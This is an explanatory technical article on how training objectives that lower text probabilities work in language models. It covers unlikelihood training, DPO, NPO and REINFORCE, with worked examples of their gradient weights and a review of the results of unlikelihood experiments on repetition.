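# Negative gradients and unlikelihood objectives in language-model training

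## Background: how fine-tuning moves a language model's probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing one. Most training raises the probability of text that developers want. A smaller set of training objectives lowers the probability of text they do not want, such as a phrase the model keeps repeating, the worse of two answers to a question, a memorised passage, or a wrong solution to a maths problem. Some of these objectives only lower probabilities, while others lower the probability of one text and raise that of another. They include unlikelihood training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), many methods of machine unlearning, and much of the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

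These methods all use what Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. A gradient lists how fast some quantity changes as each adjustable number in a model changes. Ordinary training follows the gradient that makes wanted text more likely. A negative gradient update multiplies the gradient of some text's log-likelihood by a negative coefficient, which lowers that text's probability. Tajwar and colleagues found that methods that use negative gradients tend to outperform methods that don't. Other researchers have seen negative gradients make good answers less likely or ruin a model's fluency. Most of the explanation starts from how a model turns scores into probabilities.

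### Logits, softmax and the likelihood of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one real number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

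p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and p_i its probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits count. And since every logit appears in the denominator, no token's probability can move alone.

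A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. In the same example, "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product of many probabilities quickly becomes unmanageably small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the natural logarithms of its token probabilities. It is zero if the model is certain to produce the response and negative otherwise.

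The log-likelihood of an ordinary answer is very negative. If each token of a hundred-token answer has probability 0.3, which is fairly high for a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, the log-likelihood is about -120. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the answers that small models were learning to give and found that the average log-likelihood rose from about -130 to about -90, which corresponds to a rise in probability from near 10^-56 to near 10^-39. Training had made these answers far more likely, but the chance of sampling any one of them word for word was still negligible, because the model spreads its probability over the many ways to phrase a decent answer and over many bad answers too.

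### The training stages and their data

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to raise the log-likelihood of the text in a dataset. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is minus the log of the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, the loss is 0.81 if the true next word is "all" and 2.51 if it is "that". At every position, the training program feeds in the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

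Pretraining applies this loss to enormous amounts of text, which makes the model good at continuing documents, but it may still be bad at doing what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, reproduce a case in which an early GPT model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing to train the model with the same next-token loss, now on instructions paired with good responses, such as that request followed by the French phrase.

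SFT requires someone to supply a good answer, whereas preference data requires only a judgement between two answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. In one pair, which Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred response is that it can help but may make you stink. The dispreferred response calls garlic possibly one of the best natural antibiotics and supposes it would help. Both responses are fluent, and both are a form of yes. The contrast is sharper in another pair, where the user asks what malaria is. The preferred response quotes a definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the dispreferred response is "I don't know". A method that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses has to work on both kinds of pair.

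Preference fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, and measure later changes against it. If an answer's log-likelihood was -100 under the reference model and is now -95, fine-tuning has raised it by 5, even though the answer is still very unlikely.

To measure how far the whole distribution has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

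D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Take a reference model that answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a fine-tuned one that answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the fine-tuned distribution from the reference is 0.37. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters, and the argument over whether negative gradients are "mode-seeking" turns on that order. As Tajwar and colleagues formulate the usual goal, fine-tuning should maximise a reward, meaning a numerical score for answers, minus a constant times the KL divergence from the reference model. The second term is there because the score typically comes from another trained model, which makes mistakes, and a model that moves far enough from its starting point can exploit them.

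Training responses may be on-policy or off-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model as a rule for choosing outputs). On-policy responses come from the current model. For example, a program trains on-policy if it samples eight answers to a maths problem, scores them, updates the model once and samples eight new ones. Off-policy responses are written by people or generated by another model or an older version of the same model. Nathan Lambert notes in the *Definitions & Background* chapter of the RLHF Book that "on-policy" is used more loosely in the preference-tuning literature, where it often includes responses sampled from the model as it was before preference tuning began.

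The looser usage hides a difference in how likely the model is to produce the responses. The model probably gives fairly high probability to a response it has just generated. Ren and Sutherland point out that it probably gives low probability to responses from people or other models. Lowering the probability of a likely response is quite different from lowering that of an already unlikely one.

### One upward step

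Training changes probabilities through the logits, so it helps to know how the log-probability of one token, k, responds to each logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p_k = z_k - log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now differentiate with respect to some logit z_i. The first term contributes 1 if i is k and 0 otherwise. The second contributes -exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just -p_i. So the derivative of log p_k with respect to z_i is

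- 1 - p_k, if i = k
- -p_i, if i is any other token.

An upward step on token k raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 - p_k, the probability it still lacks, and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability its token already has. The logits of the most probable alternatives therefore fall the most, while those of tokens with probability near zero barely move. The changes sum to zero because 1 - p_k is the sum of all the other probabilities.

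The table shows the effect of one such step, of size 1, on the four-word example. The next word in the training text is "that", the least likely of the four. For simplicity, the step changes the logits directly.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.443 | -0.443 | 0.334 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.328 | -0.328 | 0.278 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.148 | -0.148 | 0.150 |
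| that | -0.5 | 0.081 | +0.919 | 0.238 |

The probability of "that" nearly triples, and most of the gain comes from "all" and "the". But "your" also becomes slightly more likely, although its logit falls, because the exponential of its logit shrinks by about 14% while the sum of all four exponentials shrinks by about 15%. The sum shrinks more because the big contributors fall further. In general, a token gains probability whenever its logit changes by more than the probability-weighted average of all the changes. The matrix in Ren and Sutherland's analysis computes this comparison for every token at once. An upward step therefore guarantees that the chosen token gains probability and that the others lose probability in total, but any one of the others can still gain.

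The formula also gives the size of the gradient on the token's logit, which is 1 - p for a token with probability p. A token with probability 0.99 gets an upward push of 0.01, and a token with probability 0.01 gets 0.99. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved under mild assumptions that this scaling carries back through the network's layers. When a token's weight in the objective is fixed, the size of the gradient from that token lies between two bounds, both proportional to 1 - p. Unlikely tokens therefore dominate an update, and near-certain tokens contribute almost nothing. The same scaling applies when the coefficient is negative, so a penalty on the log-likelihood of an already improbable token pushes its logit down at nearly full strength.

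### Shared weights

Real training changes the network's weights rather than setting logits directly. The same weights produce the logits for every token in every context, so a training step on one piece of text also changes the probabilities of text that was not in the batch.

Ren and Sutherland split this influence into three factors: the model's current probabilities for the text being observed, the difference between the model's prediction and the training target, and a measure of how similarly the network processes the two inputs. Their introductory example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the network processes the two shapes similarly, but has little effect on its predictions for images that it processes differently.

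Ren and Sutherland then tracked language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters through SFT, regularly measuring the probabilities of various responses to 500 training prompts. The probabilities of the preferred answers, which the models were trained on, rose throughout. Those of rephrased preferred answers and of dispreferred answers, which SFT never shows to the model, rose slightly at first and later fell. Those of preferred answers with their words scrambled fell from start to finish. Ren and Sutherland explain that learning one answer makes similar text more likely, but also pushes down the probability of all other text because probabilities must sum to one. As the model fits its training answers, the updates shrink, the upward effect on similar text fades, and the downward effect becomes stronger than the upward one. Preferred answers to *other* training questions also became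 more likely, which they suggest may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another.

An update's side effects on other tokens can outweigh its direct effects. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles by reinforcement learning and sorted the tokens by probability. When they updated only on tokens with probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated only on those high-probability tokens. In a normal step, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that should have become more likely did. The derivative formula gives the exact direct effect on a set of logits, but a token's probability after a real update also depends on everything else in the batch.

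### Turning the sign around

Maximum-likelihood training already makes a lot of text less likely, but only indirectly. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the cross-entropy loss as a one-token reinforcement-learning problem in which the correct token gets a positive reward and every other token gets zero. The wrong tokens lose probability only because the correct one gains it. Reinforcement learning often gives wrong outputs a negative reward, and the resulting negative gradient pushes their probability down directly.

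Direct penalties use the same derivative with the sign reversed. The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to 1 - p_k, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) write out this case for reinforcement learning and warn that penalising one token forces up the probabilities of the others, including wrong ones. This is true of their combined probability, but any single one can still fall, by the same arithmetic that let "your" rise in the table.

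A training step that raises the probability of a text in the dataset moves probability to that text from others. When a step only lowers the probability of an output, other outputs must gain what it loses, because the probabilities still sum to one, but the loss does not specify which ones. That depends on the model's existing probabilities and on which texts share weights with the penalised output. The probability may go to a better answer, a different bad answer, or nonsense. Adding a preferred response to the objective identifies one output that could gain the probability, but a loss that depends only on how much more likely the preferred response is than the other can improve while both become less likely.

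## Objectives that push probability down

Tajwar and colleagues sorted the many methods of preference fine-tuning by a few properties, one of which was the negative gradient. A method has one only if its loss explicitly puts the negative coefficient on certain responses, so an answer that becomes less likely merely because another gains does not count. For a preference pair, they write the update in a general form:

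Δθ = η [ c_1 ∇log π(y_w) - c_2 ∇log π(y_l) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters (weights), η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y to the prompt. ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The preferred response is y_w, for "win", and the dispreferred one is y_l, for "lose". A method has a negative gradient if c_2 is positive, and only raises the likelihood of text in its data if c_2 is zero. The table shows how Tajwar and colleagues group the common methods.

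| Training responses | Negative gradient | No negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the model | PPO, REINFORCE | ReST, online best-of-N, online RWR |
| Fixed dataset | DPO, IPO | Pref-FT, Binary FeedMe, offline best-of-N, offline RWR |

REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples an answer, scores it, and makes it more or less likely depending on the score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a safeguard that allows several training steps on the same sample. IPO is closely related to DPO. Among the methods without a negative gradient, best-of-N trains on the highest-scoring of N answers, and ReST trains on the best few. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on every answer, weighted in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Pref-FT is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, and Binary FeedMe is another supervised method.

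Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 7. Best-of-N trains only on the answer that scored 7. RWR, with a temperature of 1, gives the four answers 0.6%, 1.7%, 4.6% and 93% of the influence. The worst answer has little influence, but that influence still makes the answer more likely. REINFORCE, as normally run, would make the two worst answers less likely.

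### Gradient ascent: a constant weight

A penalty on a single output y always changes the parameters in the same way:

Δθ = -η w ∇log π(y)

The log-likelihood of the unwanted output y falls fastest in the direction of minus its gradient. Objectives differ in w, the weight on that gradient. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) rewrites several common losses in this form. By the chain rule, w is the derivative of the loss with respect to log π(y), which is the rate at which the loss rises as the log-likelihood of y rises.

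The simplest such loss is the log-likelihood itself:

L_GA = log π(y)

Gradient ascent minimizes log π(y). The derivative of this objective with respect to log π(y) is 1, so w = 1 whatever the model currently predicts. The name comes from the ordinary prediction loss, -log π(y), which rises as log π(y) falls. Gradient ascent is the core of many methods for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The usual rationale, given in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is that the model learned the data by descending the loss, so ascending it should roughly undo the learning.

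He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, had already used gradient ascent on chat models and written of "negative gradients". They searched for inputs that made a model likely to produce a hostile sentence such as "no one will help you". They then alternated steps that lowered the sentence's probability given that input with steps that raised the probability of ordinary dialogue, and stopped once the sentence's probability was too low to meet their criterion. The loss alone would not have stopped the downward steps, because their weight stays at 1 however low the probability gets.

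Their experiments also exposed a problem with penalising whole sentences. A penalty on the log-likelihood of "i hate you" applies the same weight to "you" as to "hate", so common words in the hostile sentences sometimes became improbable in normal text too. He and Glass therefore exempted the most frequent words, which left only "hate" to penalise in this example. In a second experiment they penalised replies that the model gave too often, such as "i don't know". Every reply ends with an end-of-sentence marker, so each penalty also applied to the marker. The model began to produce long, ungrammatical replies. Reducing the penalty on the marker to a tenth helped, but removing that penalty made the replies extremely short.

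### Unlikelihood: the odds of the token

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss for a single unwanted token of probability p:

L_UL = -log(1 - p)

It is zero when the model never produces the token and grows without limit as p approaches 1. To find the weight, write u for log p, so that p = exp(u) and the derivative of p with respect to u is p itself. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 - p). Multiplying the two gives

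w = p / (1 - p)

which is the odds of the token. The weight is 9 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5, and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 - p, so gradient ascent with a step of size 1 lowers the logit by 1 - p. Unlikelihood multiplies this by p/(1 - p), so it lowers the logit by p.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Gradient ascent: weight | Gradient ascent: push on logit | Unlikelihood: weight | Unlikelihood: push on logit |
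|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model was already very unlikely to produce, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on the most likely tokens and has almost no effect on rare ones.

At each position, Welleck and colleagues add the unlikelihood loss, multiplied by a constant α, to the ordinary loss on the correct next token. Because they wanted to reduce repetition, they penalise every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. The ordinary loss lowers the logit of each bystander, meaning a token that is neither correct nor penalised, in proportion to the bystander's probability. The penalty on a token with probability p raises that logit in proportion to the bystander's probability times αp/(1 - p). With α = 1 and one penalised token,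 the two effects cancel when p = 0.5. The combined update raises all the bystanders' logits when p is above 0.5 and lowers them when it is below.

The odds also explain why this loss works on individual tokens but not on whole answers. A hundred-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a probability of about 10^-52. If the unlikelihood formula treated this answer as a single output, its weight would also be about 10^-52, and training would have almost no effect. When the formula is applied to each token separately, each has a weight of 0.43. Even the "sequence-level" version by Welleck and colleagues penalises tokens separately. The model writes a continuation, the training program finds phrases that repeat earlier ones, and the loss is applied to each token in those phrases.

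Unlikelihood training requires choosing which tokens to penalize. A simple rule can identify them when the problem is repetition. When an answer is bad because its argument is wrong, the error may not lie in any particular token, so a loss applied to the whole answer is more convenient.

### DPO: weighting by the margin

The solution in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) was to stop asking how likely an answer is, and to ask how far its likelihood has moved from the reference model. For a preference pair, let

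m = [ log π(y_w) - log π_ref(y_w) ] - [ log π(y_l) - log π_ref(y_l) ]

where π_ref is the reference model. This is the reference-adjusted margin. It is zero at the start of training, whatever the length or likelihood of the two responses, and it grows as the preferred response gains on the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = -log σ(β m)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

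The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choices in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the answers' rewards. DPO defines an answer's reward as β times the change in its log-likelihood from the reference model. Then σ(βm) is the probability of the annotator's preference under this implicit reward, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

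The derivative of the loss with respect to m is -β σ(-βm). Since m rises one for one with log π(y_w) and falls one for one with log π(y_l), both responses get the same weight with opposite signs:

w = β σ(-β m)

In the general form of Tajwar and colleagues, c_1 = c_2 = w. The sigmoid factor is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward, so pairs that the model orders wrongly get the most weight. With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05. It falls to 0.0007 once the margin reaches 50, and approaches its maximum of 0.1 if the margin falls far below zero.

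The constant β comes from the penalty on moving away from the reference model, and its effect on the weight depends on the margin. Ren and Sutherland point out that a larger β strengthens the update for a pair that the model separates worse than the reference model does, and can weaken it for a pair that the model already separates better. At a margin of -10, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the weight from 0.07 to 0.50. At a margin of +10, the same change reduces the weight from 0.027 to 0.003.

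IPO keeps the margin but replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared error, (m - 1/(2τ))², where τ is another constant. The weight becomes 2(1/(2τ) - m), which decreases linearly as the margin grows and reaches zero at a target margin of 1/(2τ), or 5 when τ = 0.1. Above the target, the weight is negative and the update raises the likelihood of the dispreferred response. IPO therefore has a negative gradient only for pairs whose margin is below the target, a condition that the grouping by Tajwar and colleagues omits.

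A token-level relative of DPO appeared half a year before it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, wanted to train on bad dialogue replies for which nobody had written a better version. For each token of a bad reply, their method samples an alternative from the model's own most likely tokens at that position, and applies the loss

L_CRINGE = log(1 + exp(s_neg - s_alt))

where s_neg is the logit of the bad token and s_alt that of the alternative. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the log-probabilities, so this is the DPO loss for a single token with β = 1 and no reference model. After "So long and thanks for", the toy model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If "all" were the bad token and "the" the sampled alternative, a step of size 1 would lower the logit of "all" by 0.57, raise that of "the" by 0.57, and leave the other two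 logits unchanged. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, CRINGE names a recipient for the probability it removes. The recipient is only the model's own guess, and nothing in the method checks that it is a good one.

### NPO: DPO without the preferred response

In unlearning there is often no preferred response. A developer may want a model to stop reciting a private address without having any particular text to put in its place. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response from it. Let r = π(y)/π_ref(y), the current probability of the unwanted response divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is

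L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

To differentiate it, note that r^β = exp(β log r), so the derivative of r^β with respect to log π(y) is β r^β. Dividing by 1 + r^β and multiplying by 2/β gives

w = 2 r^β / (1 + r^β)

The factor of 2 in the loss makes this weight exactly 1 at the start, when r = 1, so the first step is identical to a step of gradient ascent. The weight then declines, and β controls how soon. With β = 0.1, it is still about 0.77 when the response has become a hundred times less likely (r = 0.01), and about 0.013 when the log-likelihood has fallen by 50 (r = exp(-50)). With β = 1, a hundredfold drop lowers the weight to about 0.02. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 for longer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent in the limit.

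The significance of a fall of 50 in log-likelihood depends on the length of the response. In the hundred-token answer with token probabilities of 0.3, it lowers the typical token's probability to about 0.18, and many of those tokens may still be the model's first choice. In a five-token answer, the same fall makes each token about 22,000 times less likely on average. For a given β, NPO therefore mostly stops pushing down a long passage while most of its tokens are still fairly probable, but continues pushing down a short one until its tokens are very improbable.

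### REINFORCE: the baseline makes the sign

In REINFORCE, the model samples an answer y, which receives a reward R. The training program subtracts a baseline b, often the average reward of recent answers, to get the advantage A = R - b. The loss is

L_RF = -A log π(y)

with A held fixed during differentiation. If the advantage is positive, the step raises the likelihood of the answer. If it is negative, the step is a penalty with weight w = -A, the size of the advantage.

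The four answers with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 7 have an average of 4, so their advantages are -2, -1, 0 and 3. Tajwar and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which gives -0.93, -0.46, 0 and 1.39. The two lowest answers get a negative gradient even though every raw score was positive. The answer that scores 3 might be decent and get a penalty only because other answers scored higher. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, compares answers to the same prompt.

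Without the baseline, REINFORCE would push all four answers up, by 2, 3, 4 and 7, and would have no negative gradient. The average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero because the probabilities sum to one, so subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward does not change the average update. Over enough samples, pushing a poor answer up by 2 while pushing better ones up by more has the same effect as pushing the poor answer down. The baseline does change the variance, which is how much the updates from small batches scatter around the average. Tajwar and colleagues note that high variance slows learning and can lead to worse solutions. Their classification is accurate for REINFORCE as people run it, but the negative gradient there comes partly from how the algorithm estimates its update, whereas in DPO it is part of the objective itself.

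PPO reuses samples, so its loss contains the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. For a negative advantage A, the weight w is -A times this ratio. Once the ratio falls below 1 - ε, where ε is a small constant, PPO clips it and the gradient becomes zero. If ε is 0.2, training on a given batch stops penalising a token directly when its probability has dropped by a fifth. The penalty can resume if the model produces the token again in a later batch.

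### Floors and fading penalties

The table lists the five losses. A constant factor in front of a whole loss matters little because it acts like a change in learning rate. For example, Zhang and colleagues divide the DPO loss by β, so its weight starts at 0.5 for any β. Comparing how each weight changes during training is therefore more informative than comparing initial values, such as DPO's 0.05 and NPO's 1.

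| Objective | Loss | Weight w | Lower bound of the loss | What makes the weight fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log π(y) | 1 | none | nothing |
| Unlikelihood | -log(1 - p) | p/(1 - p) | 0 | a low probability of the token |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + r^β) | 2r^β/(1 + r^β) | 0 | a fall in likelihood since the reference model |
| DPO | -log σ(βm) | βσ(-βm) | 0 | a wide reference-adjusted margin |
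| REINFORCE, if A is negative | -A log π(y) | -A | none | nothing, once the model has sampled the answer |

Gradient ascent's lack of a lower bound becomes a practical problem when developers add a second term to protect the model's other abilities, such as the ordinary loss on text it should keep. Training can always lower the total loss by making the unwanted text even less likely. A further fall of 1,000 in the log-likelihood of the unwanted text outweighs a rise of 100 in the loss on the text to keep, even though the unwanted text was already impossible to sample and the damage to the model's other abilities is severe. An unlikelihood or NPO term limits how much damage can be offset this way, because the penalty can never fall below zero.

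The likelihood of a penalised response can keep falling even when the loss has a lower bound. The DPO and NPO losses approach zero but never reach it, so some gradient always remains and can keep lowering the response's log-likelihood. How far it falls in practice depends on how fast the weight on the gradient fades.

DPO's weight shrinks only if the margin between the two responses grows. With β = 0.1, if the log-likelihood of the dispreferred response falls by 50 while that of the preferred response does not change, the margin rises from zero to 50 and the weight drops to about 1.3% of its initial value, as it would under NPO. If both log-likelihoods fall by 50, the margin is still zero and the weight is still 0.05. DPO then goes on penalising the dispreferred response at the initial strength, even though that response is already exp(50) times less likely than it was. The upward push on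 the preferred response has the same weight, but it has evidently not kept that response's likelihood from falling.

REINFORCE has no weight that shrinks as an output becomes less likely, but on-policy sampling has much the same effect. An output with probability 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred samples, so its average penalty per sample is about 0.01 times the size of its advantage. For rare outputs, the average penalty therefore depends on probability in nearly the same way as in the unlikelihood loss. This effect disappears if training reuses old samples without clipping, because each pass penalises the same outputs again however rare they have become, which amounts to gradient ascent.

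The protection that NPO and DPO offer is also relative to the starting point. A dispreferred answer written by a person or another model may have a log-likelihood of -300 under the reference model, which would almost never produce it. NPO still starts with a weight of 1 on that answer and DPO with β/2, the same as for an answer the model gives often.

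## Unlikelihood training: what it fixed and what it cost

Welleck and colleagues developed the unlikelihood loss because language models kept repeating themselves. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When their model continued a sentence about a song in several languages, it alternated between Spanish and Italian, then repeated "Portuguese" until the passage ended. In the model's greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages from the test data, 44.2% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.6% in human text. The corresponding figures for the validation data were 43% and 0.5%.

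"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" (Welleck et al., 2019) argued that maximum-likelihood training was a main cause of repetition. The loss depends on the probability of the correct word, not on whether a repeated word ranks just above it, but greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked word. Training also supplies human-written text at every position, so the model never gets corrected after its own mistakes.

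### The experiment

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on Wikitext-103, which contains over 100 million words of Wikipedia text. They penalised two sets of words. A token-level loss penalised one set, the words from earlier in the passage, throughout the main training run.

The sequence-level loss applies afterwards, in a short fine-tuning run of 1,500 updates. In about half of these updates, the model greedily continues a 50-word prompt for 100 words, and the loss penalizes each word in a repeated phrase. Generated text has no correct next word, so these updates only push probabilities down. The other half continue the earlier training, which keeps raising the probability of real text.

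The table shows the results on test data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words. Beam search here keeps ten partial continuations at once and returns the most probable.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity |
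|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, but this compares greedy decoding before unlikelihood training with beam search after it. The reduction is 87% with greedy decoding both times and 97.5% with beam search both times. It is larger with beam search because beam search made the original model more repetitive and the fine-tuned models less so.

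The increase in perplexity came from the token-level penalty. Sequence-level fine-tuning alone removed more repetition than the penalty did and slightly improved perplexity, though that model also trained for longer than the baseline.

Human judges saw two continuations of the same passage and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the baseline in 41 of 50 comparisons. The model with only the token-level penalty won 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. Nucleus sampling reduces repetition without retraining by drawing at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it cut the original model's repetition to 1.5%. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling in 47 of 80 comparisons, which is not statistically significant, although a small group of language-processing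 researchers preferred it in 30 of 36. The loss therefore solved a problem that was severe for greedy and beam search but fairly mild for random sampling.

In two appendix experiments, Welleck and colleagues penalised random words in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Penalising 10% of the words reduced greedy repetition on validation data from 42.9% to 25.3%, while penalising repeated phrases reduced it to 13.0%. Part of the benefit therefore came from making the model's own greedy choices less likely in general. Penalising 90% of the words left greedy repetition at 43.4% and halved the number of different words the model used.

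In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Sequence-level unlikelihood cut its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, and perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, so they concluded that the model's quality had held up. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text lowered perplexity to 15.82. The two runs differed in more than the penalty, so it's unclear how much of the gap the penalty caused.

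### Words that ought to repeat

Over-suppression means lowering the probability of acceptable outputs because they resemble, or share tokens with, the penalised ones. The clearest example is a word that should repeat, such as the subject's name in a biography, or "the" and "of" in almost any English passage. After such a word first appears, the token-level loss penalises it at every later position where it isn't the correct next word.

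The exemption for the correct word doesn't fully protect it. Suppose that "the" has already appeared, and that in contexts like the present one writers use it next 60% of the time. Ordinary training has its lowest average loss when the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6. The unlikelihood term adds a penalty in the other 40% of cases. If "the" is the only penalised word and has probability p, the average loss is, up to a constant,

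-0.6 log p - 0.4 (1 + α) log(1 - p)

With α = 1, this is lowest at p = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Even a perfectly trained model would underestimate the probability of "the", and if the only alternative were "a", greedy decoding would choose "a" every time.

In the experiment, this effect was small. The original model's top prediction was an incorrect repeat at 35.2% of positions and a correct repeat at 27.5%. After token-level training, these figures fell to 31.1% and 26.6%. The penalty removed more than four incorrect repeats for each correct one.

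The sequence-level loss has no correct word to exempt, so it makes no exemptions. If it penalises repeated four-word sequences, a politician's biography can mention "the House of Representatives" only once without penalty. The loss seems to have reduced repetition too much. After sequence-level fine-tuning, only 0.03% of four-word sequences were repeats with nucleus sampling at 0.9, a twentieth of the human rate.

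### Effects on the other words

The penalty also affects words that are neither correct nor penalised. In the gradient analysis by Welleck and colleagues, with α = 1 and a single penalised word, the logits of these other words switch from falling to rising when the penalised word's probability passes 0.5. When several words are penalised, their odds add up, and the switch comes when the sum reaches 1/α. At α = 1, ten penalised words with probability 0.05 each have combined odds of only 0.53, so the other words' logits still fall.

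Wrong words that aren't penalized can gain probability even below the switch. In the earlier four-word example, where the correct next word was "that", an ordinary step of size 1 lowered the probability of "the" from 0.328 to 0.278. If "all" is penalized with α = 1 because it appeared earlier, the same step raises "the" to 0.362. The penalty takes an extra 0.119 of probability from "all", and 70% of that goes to "the", which is also wrong but was already fairly likely.

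Some later researchers have attributed unstable training to the updates that unlikelihood makes to tokens other than the penalized one. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces the instability to the factor p/(1 - p) in these updates, where p is the penalized token's probability. The factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, but each update is the factor multiplied by the other token's own probability, and those probabilities add up to only 1 - p. The updates therefore add up to p. If p is 0.99, the factor is 99, but the other tokens share a probability of 0.01, so their logits rise by a total of 0.99.

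*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves a version of this for groups of penalised tokens. The sizes of the updates to all logits add up to twice the penalised probability, so their total can never exceed 2. The loss itself grows without limit, which can cause numerical trouble, so *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for training models that fill in masked text, keeps p away from 1.

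### Copying and contradiction in dialogue

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the loss to several chatbot faults, including copying. In the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, where a speaker has encyclopaedia passages to draw on, a model trained by likelihood copied 44.1% of the word sequences in its replies from the conversation or the passages, compared with 16.0% for people. A penalty on copied phrases lowered this to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. A penalty on both faults lowered repetition to 0.9%, but copying fell only to 31.3%.

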